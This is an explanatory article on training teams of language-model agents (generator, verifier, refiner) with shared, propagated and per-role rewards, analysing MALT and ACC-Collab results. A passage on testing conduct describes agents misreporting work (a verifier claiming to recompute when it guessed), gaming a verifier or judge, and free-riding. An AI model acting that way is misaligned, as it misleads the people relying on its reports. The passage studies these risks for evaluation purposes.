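# Role-specific reward and preference signals for training teams of language-model agents

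## What does it mean to train language models as a team with roles?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often split a hard task among several calls to a model and give each call a fixed job, or role, such as planning, answering, or checking the answer. The roles pass text to each other in a set order, called the workflow. Early systems relied on prompts alone. Since late 2024, researchers have also trained the roles together, changing weights so that each role gets better at its job within the team. This training produces specialists, each of which is a model or a small set of added weights fitted to one role.

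Training needs a signal, a score or comparison that marks one output as better than another. When a model works alone on a maths problem, the signal is easy to get because a program can check the final answer against the known one. A team also produces a final answer, but most of its members did not write it.

Take a workflow with three roles. A generator answers a question. A verifier reads the question and the answer and comments on any faults. A refiner reads all of this and writes the answer that the team hands in. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, trained this workflow. (Strictly, a verifier judges whether an answer is correct, and a critic writes feedback on it. The MALT verifier does the critic's job under the other name.)

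Before training, only a prompt makes a model a verifier. The prompt in *Dr. MAS* (2026), for instance, tells the model to check each reasoning step in a solver's latest solution and end with a verdict of "approve" or "reject". A capable general model will follow these instructions, but it has had little practice in the role. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* that next-token prediction is not aimed at the planning and interaction that such work requires, and Motwani and colleagues add that the base model's training data lacks exposure to these roles. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* that the model in each role has usually learned to answer alone, so a generator has not learned to adjust to its reviewer.

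The same paper shows roughly how much prompting can achieve. In its workflow closest to the example, a generator answers, an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique, and the generator tries again, for up to three turns on maths. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 25.9% of the maths problems with one direct answer and 28.7% with the loop. On programming tasks, it solved 12.6% with a direct answer and 12.0% with the loop. Prompting helped more in workflows with three copies working in parallel, adding up to about nine percentage points on maths with a 4-billion-parameter model.

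Reinforcement learning with separate weights for each role then raised the 1.7-billion-parameter loop's maths score to 57.6%. The same model, trained to answer alone, went from 25.9% to 49.9%, so most of the gain came from training itself and a smaller part from the team. Zeng and colleagues ran each configuration once, with a fixed random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Three training methods

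Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The trainer collects good outputs and raises their probability under the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input that the role receives, $y$ is a good output, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token. For the verifier, $x$ contains the question and the generator's answer, and $y$ is a comment worth imitating. The method does not use bad comments or specify who decides which comments are good.

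Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does use the bad ones. It works on preference pairs: two outputs for the same input, one of them marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(y^+) - m_\theta(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad m_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

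The better output is $y^+$ and the worse one is $y^-$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity $m_\theta(y)$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of an output from its value under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. An update pushes the probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between $m_\theta(y^+)$ and $m_\theta(y^-)$, so it can fall even while $y^+$ becomes less likely, provided the log-probability of $y^-$ falls faster.

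Policy-gradient training, the third method, dispenses with a fixed dataset. The model samples its own outputs, a rule or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. What counts is the advantage, meaning how much better an output scored than the outputs next to it. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score. (Reinforcement learning calls that network a critic, which has nothing to do with the critic role.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with a group of samples for the same question, 64 of them in its experiments, in a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. With scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ the advantage of output $i$ is

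$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the output gets this same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight score the same, the formula would divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the denominator to avoid this, though the model still learns nothing from such a group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong sample. The comparison also assumes that all members of the group respond to the same input. Planners and verifiers respond to different inputs, which is one reason *SAGE* (2026) normalises scores separately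 for each role.

*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in a common framework. Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of outputs, and they differ in how they weight each output and where the outputs come from. Supervised fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1, while DPO and GRPO use weights that vary and can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on outputs collected beforehand, while GRPO trains on outputs from the current model. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a simple method trained on fresh samples performed about as well early on as the same method trained on older samples, and clearly better later. Old data is probably a bigger problem for a team, since a verifier comment collected last week responds to a generator that has since changed.

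### One set of weights or several

The roles can all share one set of weights, each have their own, or share weights only with related roles. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) treats this choice as a mapping from roles to models. When all roles map to the same model, they differ only in their prompts and places in the workflow. Giving each role its own model takes more memory and computation.

Adapters give each role its own weights while training far fewer of them. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model. In LoRA, the common design, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix in the base. At rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while full training would change 16.8 million. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses one frozen base with three adapters, one each for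 planning search queries, selecting evidence and writing the answer. All three go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins.

With shared weights, every role's examples train the same parameters. This pools the data, so what the model learns about arithmetic while verifying may also help it generate. But an update meant for the verifier also changes the generator. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, compared shared and separate weights on games, planning, code and maths and concluded that the choice depends on the task. In the maths and code workflows of Zeng and colleagues, separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, but some runs declined afterwards.

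Whether roles share weights is a separate choice from whether they share a reward. Zeng and colleagues gave every role the same reward even where each had its own adapter. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a searcher and a generator that share a single model but earn different rewards, and they add the two losses into one update. Published systems often differ in both respects, and comparing two such systems cannot show which difference mattered.

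### Where a role's signal comes from

All three methods need a way to decide which verifier comments were good. The usual starting point is an outcome reward, which scores the team's final result as 1 if correct and 0 if not. A shared reward gives every role that score unchanged. A propagated reward, which MALT uses, scores a single message by running the workflow onward from it several times and averaging the results. A per-role judgement instead scores a role's output directly, without using the team's result.

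In this invented example, one agent does its job correctly but the team still fails. A coat costs £50. The shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price, so the coat should sell for £36. The generator adds the discounts together and answers £35. The verifier correctly comments that the second discount applies to £40, not £50. The refiner still takes £5 off the £40 and submits £35, so the rollout (one complete run of the workflow on one problem) fails.

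Suppose the system samples four comments on the same wrong answer, including the one above (comment A), and the refiner writes three final answers after each comment. The shared reward uses only the first final answer's score, while the propagated reward averages the scores of all three. A judge who knows the arithmetic also marks each comment right or wrong. The advantages, computed across the four comments with the formula above, are in brackets.

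| Verifier's comment on "£35" | Shared reward | Propagated reward | Per-role judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the second discount applies to £40 | 0 (−1) | 2/3 (+1.41) | 1 (+1) |
| B: the answer is correct | 1 (+1) | 1/3 (0) | 0 (−1) |
| C: the discounts multiply to 2% | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1) |
| D: the second discount is wrong, redo it | 1 (+1) | 1/3 (0) | 1 (+1) |

Under the shared reward, training makes the correct comment A rarer and the false comment B more common, because the refiner happened to redo the sum after B. This chance effect should average out over enough rollouts. If comments like A raise the chance of a correct final answer, they will receive a higher reward on average. The propagated reward estimates the same quantity with less noise but requires extra runs. Both rewards measure how useful a comment is to this particular refiner.

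Per-role judgement measures whether an output is correct, not how much it helps the next role. Comment D gets full marks for being right, although it gave the refiner little to work with. Per-role judgement also needs a judge, and judging whether a plan is sound before anyone has carried it out is harder than checking a percentage.

Park and colleagues describe the same problem for a searcher that gathers documents and a generator that answers from them. A single reward for the final answer can penalize the searcher when the generator misreads sufficient evidence, and the generator when poor search has made the question unanswerable. But rewarding the searcher for sufficient evidence alone ignores whether the current generator can use it. Their compromise is to let the generator abstain, and to reward the searcher when an outside check finds the evidence sufficient and the generator does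 not abstain. The generator's abstentions therefore affect the searcher's reward, but its wrong answers no longer do.

Mixtures like this are common. A role-specific reward is any score whose rule differs from role to role, and Zhao and colleagues simply add one to the team's reward:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{loc}}_{t,i}$$

for role $i$ at turn $t$, with $\alpha$ set to 1 and not tuned further. In their programming team the shared part is the share of trusted tests that the finished program passes. The coder's local part is the pass rate of its own code. The tester's is the rate at which a known correct program passes the tests it wrote, which catches false tests but has an evident gap: a trivial test that any program would pass also earns full marks. Here the team term has to supply the incentive to write tests that find bugs.

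*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, May 2026) surveys the wider field and sorts rewards into eight families: the shared team outcome, an individual agent's outcome, role-specific rubrics, scores for single steps, tool use, debate or verifier judgements, orchestration (how well a lead agent splits and delegates the work), and hybrids of the other seven. Zhang, an independent researcher, does not claim that the curated pool of 84 entries is exhaustive, so the counts describe only that pool. Of the 51 entries with a reward tag, 15 are hybrids, 10 use a shared reward and only 3 have the role-specific tag. The families also don't match the distinction drawn above. For example, Zhang files MALT under role-specific rewards, although all of its scores are derived from the team's final answer.

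### Four tests of a specialist

Papers in this area tend to report that their specialists are better, usually on the grounds that the team got more answers right. That is one test of improvement, and its result depends heavily on what the trained team is compared with. A trained team can easily beat an untrained one. Zeng and colleagues also put a model trained to answer alone into every role of the untrained workflow, and this control matched or beat two of their three trained workflows.

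Each role can also be tested separately on its own job, such as whether the verifier catches errors or whether the generator's first answer is right. The results can differ from the team's. When Zeng and colleagues graded each solving role on its own answers, the solvers scored below the model trained alone in every maths configuration, including those where the team as a whole scored above it. The team reward had also given credit to outputs that were wrong but were part of a successful run, like comment B in the table. Park and colleagues tested their roles one at a time. They had another model judge the searcher's evidence, and they gave the generator the evidence that rival systems had retrieved, so that any difference in answers had to come from the generator.

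A verifier may learn a shorthand that only the refiner it trained with can interpret, and scores measured with that refiner won't reveal this. The direct test is to pair a specialist with partners it did not train with. Motwani and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing one trained role at a time with the untrained model. Accuracy dropped, but the untrained model was both unfamiliar and less skilled, so the result doesn't separate the two causes. Park and colleagues paired searchers and generators from different checkpoints, but these partners still came from the same training run. A stricter test would use an equally capable partner from an unrelated run.

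The last test is of conduct, meaning the absence of harmful or deceptive behaviour. A verifier might claim to have recomputed a sum when it only guessed, or a generator might learn to phrase a weak step so that the verifier accepts it. Measuring accuracy will not reveal either habit, and training for accuracy may even reinforce it, since under a shared reward the guessing verifier is rewarded whenever its guess is right. Zhang lists milder problems, such as agents that free-ride on the team's reward or pad their messages to please a judge, and warns that a judge and a policy from the same model family can drift together until the judge's score carries no information. To find such conduct, someone has to read the messages or set up a situation in which cheating would be rewarded. Most of the training experiments are preprints on open models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and finding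 no misconduct in models of that size is weak evidence about models capable of more elaborate deception.

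## How can one graded answer train a generator, a verifier and a refiner?

In MALT, a program checks only the refiner's final answer against the known one. Motwani and colleagues (December 2024, revised October 2025) turn that check into separate training data for all three roles. They run the workflow many times on each question in a branching pattern to see how the result changes when one role's output changes and everything before it stays the same.

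### Growing and grading the tree

For each training question, the generator writes $n$ answers. The verifier then writes $n$ critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes $n$ final answers for each critique. Motwani and colleagues set $n = 3$, which produces 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 model outputs and 27 complete rollouts per question. At this stage, all three roles use the same untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different prompts.

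Each refinement $r$ scores 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging then carries the scores up the tree, first to each critique $v$ and then to each generator answer $g$:

$$\mathcal{V}(v_{j,k}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\mathcal{V}(r_{j,k,l}), \qquad \mathcal{V}(g_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{V}(v_{j,k})$$

Here $j$ indexes the generator's answers, $k$ the critiques of each answer, and $l$ the refinements that follow each critique. A critique's value is the share of its three refinements that are correct, and a generator answer's value is the share of correct refinements among the nine that follow from it. Both values estimate the team's chance of success from that point on.

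MALT computes these values from the averages above, without training a network to predict them, and trains with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Zhang's survey describes MALT as using process reward models (models trained to score intermediate steps) with a hand-made rubric for each role, followed by policy-gradient training, but the MALT paper contains none of these.

Before training, a threshold turns each value into a label. Outputs with a value above 0.5 count as correct and all others as incorrect.

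### From values to training data

Take one generator answer with three critiques, whose refinements succeed three, two and zero times out of three.

| Critique | Correct refinements | Value | Label | Refiner pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | correct | 0 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | correct | 2 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | incorrect | 0 |

The generator's answer has a value of (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 5/9, so it is labeled "correct". A preference pair needs a shared input, so it can only join outputs with the same parent in the tree. The refiner's input includes the critique, so only refinements of the same critique can form a pair. Under critique 2, each of the two correct refinements is preferred to the wrong one, which gives two pairs. Critiques 1 and 3 give none because their refinements all scored the same. For the verifier, critiques 1 and 2 are each preferred to critique 3, which gives two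 more pairs. No pair ranks critique 1 above critique 2, although critique 1 led to more correct answers.

Because the nine refinements are sampled at random, one of the two correct refinements after critique 2 could have been wrong instead. That single change would lower critique 2 to 1/3 and the generator answer to 4/9, flipping both labels. The verifier would still get two pairs, but critique 2 would be a losing example instead of a winning one, and the generator answer would drop out of the supervised fine-tuning data.

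Motwani and colleagues considered a simpler rule, which labels each output by the majority of its children's labels. This usually gives the same label as averaging, but the two can differ. If three critiques have values of 2/3, 2/3 and 0, the generator's answer has an average value of 4/9 and is labelled "incorrect", while a majority vote would label it "correct". Motwani and colleagues prefer the average as more principled because it uses all the final answers.

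In one of the paper's preference pairs for the refiner, the problem is about Marco, who has 500 cards, a quarter of them duplicates, and trades a fifth of the duplicates for new cards. The generator correctly answers 25. In the rejected refinement, the model works out 25 again, then does needless arithmetic about the remaining duplicates and submits 125. The accepted refinement also makes a needless calculation but still submits 25. The pair teaches the refiner to keep an answer that is already correct.

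Useful contrasts like this one are scarce. The trees yielded roughly 2,000 to 6,000 pairs, depending on the role and the benchmark, from training sets of about 7,500 to 9,700 questions. A likely reason is that the low sampling temperature of 0.3 makes repeated outputs similar, so siblings tend to succeed or fail together.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains a separate adapter for each role on that role's outputs labeled "correct". In the example above, those are one generator answer, two critiques and five refinements. The verifier and refiner then train with DPO on their pairs, but the generator does not. When Motwani and colleagues tried DPO on the generator too, its MATH accuracy went from 52.25% to 51.25%. They suspect that Llama's developers had already used DPO on very similar data, so a second round overfits. That may be right, but a one-point change on their test sets could also be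 noise.

### What the label "correct" leaves out

A wrong output can get the label "correct". In another of the paper's examples, the question is what a field of pumps is churning oil out of. The generator chooses "service station", the verifier points out that the question is about the source of the oil, and the refiner correctly answers "ground". This example comes from the trained system, but a similar rollout in the training tree would score 1 and raise the value of the generator's wrong answer. If most of the refinements below that answer were also correct, the generator would train on "service station" as a good answer.

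A mistaken critique can also get credit for a correct final answer if the verifier objects to a sound step and the refiner ignores the objection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the equivalent problem for single reasoning steps, where a sampled continuation can reach the correct answer by an invalid path.

Correct outputs can also be labeled incorrect. In the coat example from the previous section, MALT would label comment A correct and comments B and D incorrect, because only A led to the right price more than half the time. D would lose to A in the verifier's training pairs just as B would, even though D found the faulty step and B approved a wrong answer, so these pairs would be poor training for checking arithmetic.

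The tree gives a fair measure of a critique's effect. Two critiques of the same answer share everything that came before them, so apart from luck, a gap between their values comes from the critiques themselves. Motwani and colleagues claim that the method also determines which model introduced an error, but the tree doesn't support this, because mistakes in different roles can produce the same values.

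Suppose the generator answers correctly, but the refiner makes the answer wrong in all nine refinements, whatever the critique. The generator's answer then gets a value of 0 and drops out of the generator's training data. The refiner made every mistake, but these outputs give it no pairs, because there is no correct refinement to pair with a wrong one. The verifier gets no pairs either. The method therefore has the most trouble correcting the mistakes that a role makes most consistently.

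The training set must also include known answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train verifiers as safety critics, but the grade would then have to measure harm, which a check on the final answer alone does not do.

### How noisy are the labels?

A critique's label depends on three sampled refinements. Suppose one critique leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time and another critique of the same answer does so 40% of the time. The better critique has a 35% chance of producing at most one correct refinement and being labelled "incorrect", and the worse one has the same chance of being labelled "correct". When the two labels differ and form a pair, the pair ranks the worse critique first about 23% of the time. Wider gaps make this error rarer, and at 90% against 10% it would affect fewer than one pair in a thousand.

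*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) gives a rough idea of the noise in practice. It used sampled continuations to score single actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop where hand-written rules can also score each page. Given two actions from the same state, the sampled scores agreed with the rules in up to 82% of cases. The rate of agreement depended on the number of samples and the model that produced the continuations.

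More samples reduce the noise, but the tree grows quickly. Halving the standard error of a critique's value takes four times as many refinements. Raising $n$ from 3 to 12 for every role would increase the outputs per question from 39 to 1,884. Keeping three answers and three critiques per answer, but sampling twelve refinements after each critique, would take only 120. Adding a second round of critique and refinement at $n = 3$ would bring the total to 363, which is one reason methods for longer exchanges, such as ACC-Collab, need a different way to build pairs. Motwani and colleagues suggest pruning the tree as it grows.

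Drawing more samples can't remove label errors caused by the limits of the model that completes each solution. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in sampled step labels to these limits, since the labels only estimate that model's chance of reaching the right answer. In MALT, the untrained refiner completes the solutions, so a precise critique that only a better refiner could use will get a low value, however many times the untrained one tries. The refiner then improves in training, but the verifier's labels still reflect the untrained refiner because MALT builds its trees only once.

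The most detailed comparison of sampled labels with direct judgements also concerns reasoning steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to score the steps of maths solutions, using labels from sampled continuations, from a larger language model acting as judge, or from people. They then measured how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution and picked the best of eight solutions.

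| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The sampled labels did worst at finding errors, even compared with a judge that labelled the same solutions. They did slightly better at picking solutions with correct final answers, though the differences are small and a simple majority vote scored 66.2. If this carries over to roles, propagated labels should be better suited to a verifier meant only to raise the team's score than to one that must report errors accurately. However, a critique is only loosely comparable to a reasoning step, because it is a whole message that another model has to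 act on.

The threshold matters here too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes two common labels for a step. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label counts the step as correct if at least one succeeds. MALT uses a third kind, which applies a threshold of one half to the average. When Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, their models got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. Most continuations from a sound step in a hard problem may still fail, so a high threshold labels the step as wrong. MALT's threshold will mislabel sound critiques on hard questions in the same way. Motwani and colleagues argue that a lower threshold would let in more noisy examples and a higher one would leave too little data, but they leave other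 values for future work.

### Does the method have to improve the team?

The appendix to MALT argues that training on these labels raises $J$, the probability that a single run of the workflow ends in a correct answer. It treats the workflow as a three-step decision process in which the generator acts on the question, the verifier on the question and answer, and the refiner on the question, the answer and the verifier's output.

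The argument works in an ideal case where the values are exact. Every output above the threshold is then better than every output below it, so moving probability from the low group to the high group cannot make performance worse. This holds even when all three roles change at once, provided that no role gets worse in any situation it might face. The policy improvement theorem is a standard reinforcement learning result to this effect. MALT departs from the ideal case in several ways.

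One is the accuracy of the values. The appendix bounds the error for all the generator answers at once:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Mn/\delta)}{2n^2}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 7,500 questions, $n = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer with an estimated value of 5/9 could have any true value. This is a worst case over 22,500 answers, and the typical error is much smaller, but the bound can't support a claim of guaranteed improvement. It is also too optimistic, because it treats the nine refinements below an answer as independent, when each group of three responds to the same critique and will tend to succeed or fail together.

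Another gap lies in the step from labels to DPO. The appendix uses a theorem under which the trained policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(\hat{Q}(h,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $h$ is the input, $a$ is an output and $\hat{Q}$ is its label, 1 or 0. Motwani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, so an output with the label "correct" should become $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely relative to one with the label "incorrect". The theorem assumes noisy preferences, in which the output labelled correct wins a comparison about 73% of the time. In MALT's data it wins every time. With such one-sided data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens past 148, and what limits the gap is when training stops. Even if the theorem applied exactly, it would favour outputs labelled "correct" without distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 1.

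The verifier learned only from critiques of the untrained generator's answers, so its training may not carry over to the trained generator's answers. This has to be tested by experiment, and $J$ is easy to measure because it is the team's accuracy on one run without voting.

### What the experiments found

Motwani and colleagues trained and tested MALT separately on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), CommonsenseQA or CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and GSM8K (school-level word problems). The full system runs the workflow three times and takes a majority vote, which requires nine model calls per question, compared with one for the single-model baseline.

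| System | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.50 | 74.50 | 84.25 |
| One untrained model, voting | 52.50 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| One fine-tuned model, voting | 54.50 | 78.75 | 84.75 |
| Three untrained roles | 51.75 | 77.50 | 84.75 |
| Three untrained roles, voting | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| Three roles, supervised fine-tuning only | 52.50 | 75.50 | 80.00 |
| MALT without voting | 52.25 | 77.50 | 83.50 |
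| MALT, voting | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |

In the headline comparison, between the first and last rows, MATH accuracy rises by 7.75 points, a relative gain of 15.7%. (The 14.14% that Zhang's survey quotes comes from the first version of the paper.) But the untrained workflow with voting already gains 4 of the 7.75 points. Training adds 3.75 points on MATH, 2.5 on CSQA and 3.5 on GSM8K over that workflow, which makes the same number of calls (nine). MALT also beats a three-round debate among three untrained agents, which also takes nine calls and scored 52.00 on MATH, 71.25 on CSQA and 86.75 on GSM8K.

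Without voting, the benefit of training disappears. MALT's single runs differ from those of the untrained workflow by +0.5, 0 and −1.25 points. These differences estimate the change in $J$ and show no sign of the increase expected according to the appendix. After supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.75% to 80.00%, although every training example had the label "correct". DPO for the verifier and refiner then made no real difference on MATH, but it recovered 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2 on CSQA, so the losing examples do seem to help.

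Voting adds 7 points to MALT's accuracy on GSM8K but only 2.25 to the untrained workflow's, apparently because MALT's mistakes vary more from run to run. Voting can only fix mistakes that vary in this way. If each question had the same 83.5% chance of success on every run, a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time, while a team that repeated its mistakes exactly would stay at 83.5%. MALT reaches 90.5% with voting, which is closer to the first case. Motwani and colleagues reached a similar view after reading samples of the output. They found that the trained system could solve problems it previously couldn't, but that it also hallucinated in some runs, and voting filtered out many of these failures. These results give no reason to prefer MALT to prompting when the system can be run only once.

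The test sets were also small. Motwani and colleagues drew random subsets of 100 questions with four seeds, so each score comes from about 400 graded answers. The standard error is around 2.5 points for a score near 50% and 1.5 points for one near 90%. None of the three gains over the untrained workflow with voting is convincing alone. If the gains are independent, they average 3.25 points with a standard error of about 1.7. A real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

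The evidence is stronger on GSM-Symbolic P1, a harder test that rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers and adds a clause to each one. The system trained on ordinary GSM8K scored 84.75%, compared with 75.25% for the untrained workflow with voting and 76.75% for a fine-tuned baseline with voting. The untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many, scored 88.25%. The 9.5-point gain over the untrained workflow is hard to attribute to sampling error if these subsets were as large as the others. It also suggests that training did more than help the models memorise GSM8K.

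### Did the roles become specialists?

Accuracy dropped when Motwani and colleagues put the untrained model back into one role at a time, so the trained weights were contributing something within the team. These swaps can't show what each role had learned, because they measure only the team's final answer. In another experiment, they removed the verifier, gave the refiner an empty critique and asked it to improve the answer directly. The refiner had trained on inputs that included critiques, so part of any loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the verifier's absence.

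The most direct evidence of the verifier's own work is a single example. Billy has two sisters, twice as many brothers, and twelve sodas to share equally among his siblings. The generator assumes four siblings and answers three sodas each. The untrained verifier repeats the calculation with four siblings and approves it. The trained verifier rereads the question, counts four brothers and two sisters, and says the right answer is two sodas each.

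That is a better check, but it also hands the refiner the finished answer, as the verifier did in the oil-pump example. Propagated labels reward this, since a critique that contains the right answer is about as useful to a refiner as any critique can be. The verifier may therefore be turning into a second solver, and its success would then be weak evidence that it can explain a fault to another agent. Deleting the proposed answer from each critique and checking whether the refiner still improves would help separate solving from explaining. So would counting how often the verifier approves wrong answers and rejects right ones, before and after training.

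Motwani and colleagues also did not compare their propagated labels with per-role judgements. A fairly simple experiment would keep the same trees, base model and training steps, but have a judge label each critique by whether its claims about the generator's answer are true. MALT's results show that a team can gain from propagated labels when it votes, but they do not show whether a different signal would have produced a better verifier.

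## What should a preference pair compare when agents talk over several rounds?

MALT stops after one critique and one refinement, so its tree can cover every message in the workflow. Many teams talk for longer. An actor proposes an answer, a critic comments, and the actor answers again, sometimes for five rounds. Each message affects all later ones, so it is hard to find two that a trainer can compare fairly.

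The coat in the first section should sell for £36. In one conversation, the actor opens with £36, the critic writes "this looks right", and the team submits £36. In another, the actor opens with £35 and the critic correctly objects to the second discount, but the actor never fixes the sum. Training the critic on a pair that ranks its first message above its second makes a correct objection less likely, even though the two messages replied to different answers.

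A joint-outcome preference pair should compare two possible next messages that reply to the same conversation history, as in MALT. The preferred message leads to a better final result for the team. Methods differ in where they get the two messages and how they estimate each one's effect on that result.

### Steering the discussion with the known answer

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains an actor and a critic that talk for five rounds. After the first round, the actor sees the question, its own last answer and the critic's last comment. Only the actor's final answer counts. As in MALT, the value of a message is the chance that the team ends with the right answer once the message has been sent. Estornell and colleagues estimate this chance by simulating one further round several times and taking the share of right answers. This takes less compute than simulating the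 whole discussion, but it favours messages that help immediately. A comment that makes the actor recheck a step, but only helps two rounds later, gets little credit.

Estornell and colleagues build preference pairs by producing three versions of a message at each round: an ordinary one, one steered towards the right answer and one steered towards a wrong answer. The steering prompt names a target answer for the message to support. They chose this over sampling many versions of each message and preferring the highest-valued one to the lowest, because a model that does badly on a task rarely writes a good message to learn from, and sampling enough messages for both roles takes a lot of computation.

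A threshold $\varepsilon$ then decides which versions form a pair:

| Test | Preferred message | Rejected message |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the right answer raises the value by at least $\varepsilon$ | steered towards the right answer | ordinary |
| Otherwise, steering towards a wrong answer lowers the value by at least $\varepsilon$ | ordinary | steered towards a wrong answer |
| Neither | none | none |

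Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the actor has just answered £35, but the right price is £36. An ordinary comment leads to the right price in 40% of the simulated rounds, a comment steered towards £36 in 80%, and a comment steered towards £35 in 30%. The gain of 0.4 from the helpful steered comment exceeds $\varepsilon$, so that comment is preferred to the ordinary one. If the ordinary comment already succeeded 80% of the time and the helpful one 90%, the gain of 0.1 would be too small. The ordinary comment would then be paired with the misleading one and preferred to it, with a gap of 0.5.

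DPO trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary conversation as input, without the target answer. Estornell and colleagues add a term to the loss that raises the probability of the preferred message, because that probability can fall under DPO alone.

The critic learns first, while the actor stays fixed, and the actor then learns to respond to the trained critic. One pass through both steps produces ACC-Collab, and a second pass produces ACC-Collab+.

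### What ACC-Collab gained and lost

The experiments cover five question-answering benchmarks and three open models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The table gives percentage accuracy on three of the benchmarks after five rounds. BoolQ asks yes-no questions about a passage, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BBH is a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. The first results column shows the higher of two baselines in which untrained copies of the same model debate.

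| Model and benchmark | Untrained debate | Only the actor trained | Only the critic trained | Both trained, one pass | Both trained, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 81.1 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 63.5 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3, BBH | 51.4 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 79.8 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 56.2 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
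| Mistral, BBH | 46.2 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2, BoolQ | 75.9 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-2, MMLU | 57.8 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-2, BBH | 44.9 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 47.5 |

On the other two benchmarks, SciQ and ARC, one pass of training gained 0.7 to 4.6 points over the untrained debate. The team trained for one pass beat every baseline in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though in a few by less than half a point. Supervised fine-tuning, one of the baselines, reached only 79.8% on BoolQ with Llama-3, so extra training alone does not explain the gain there.

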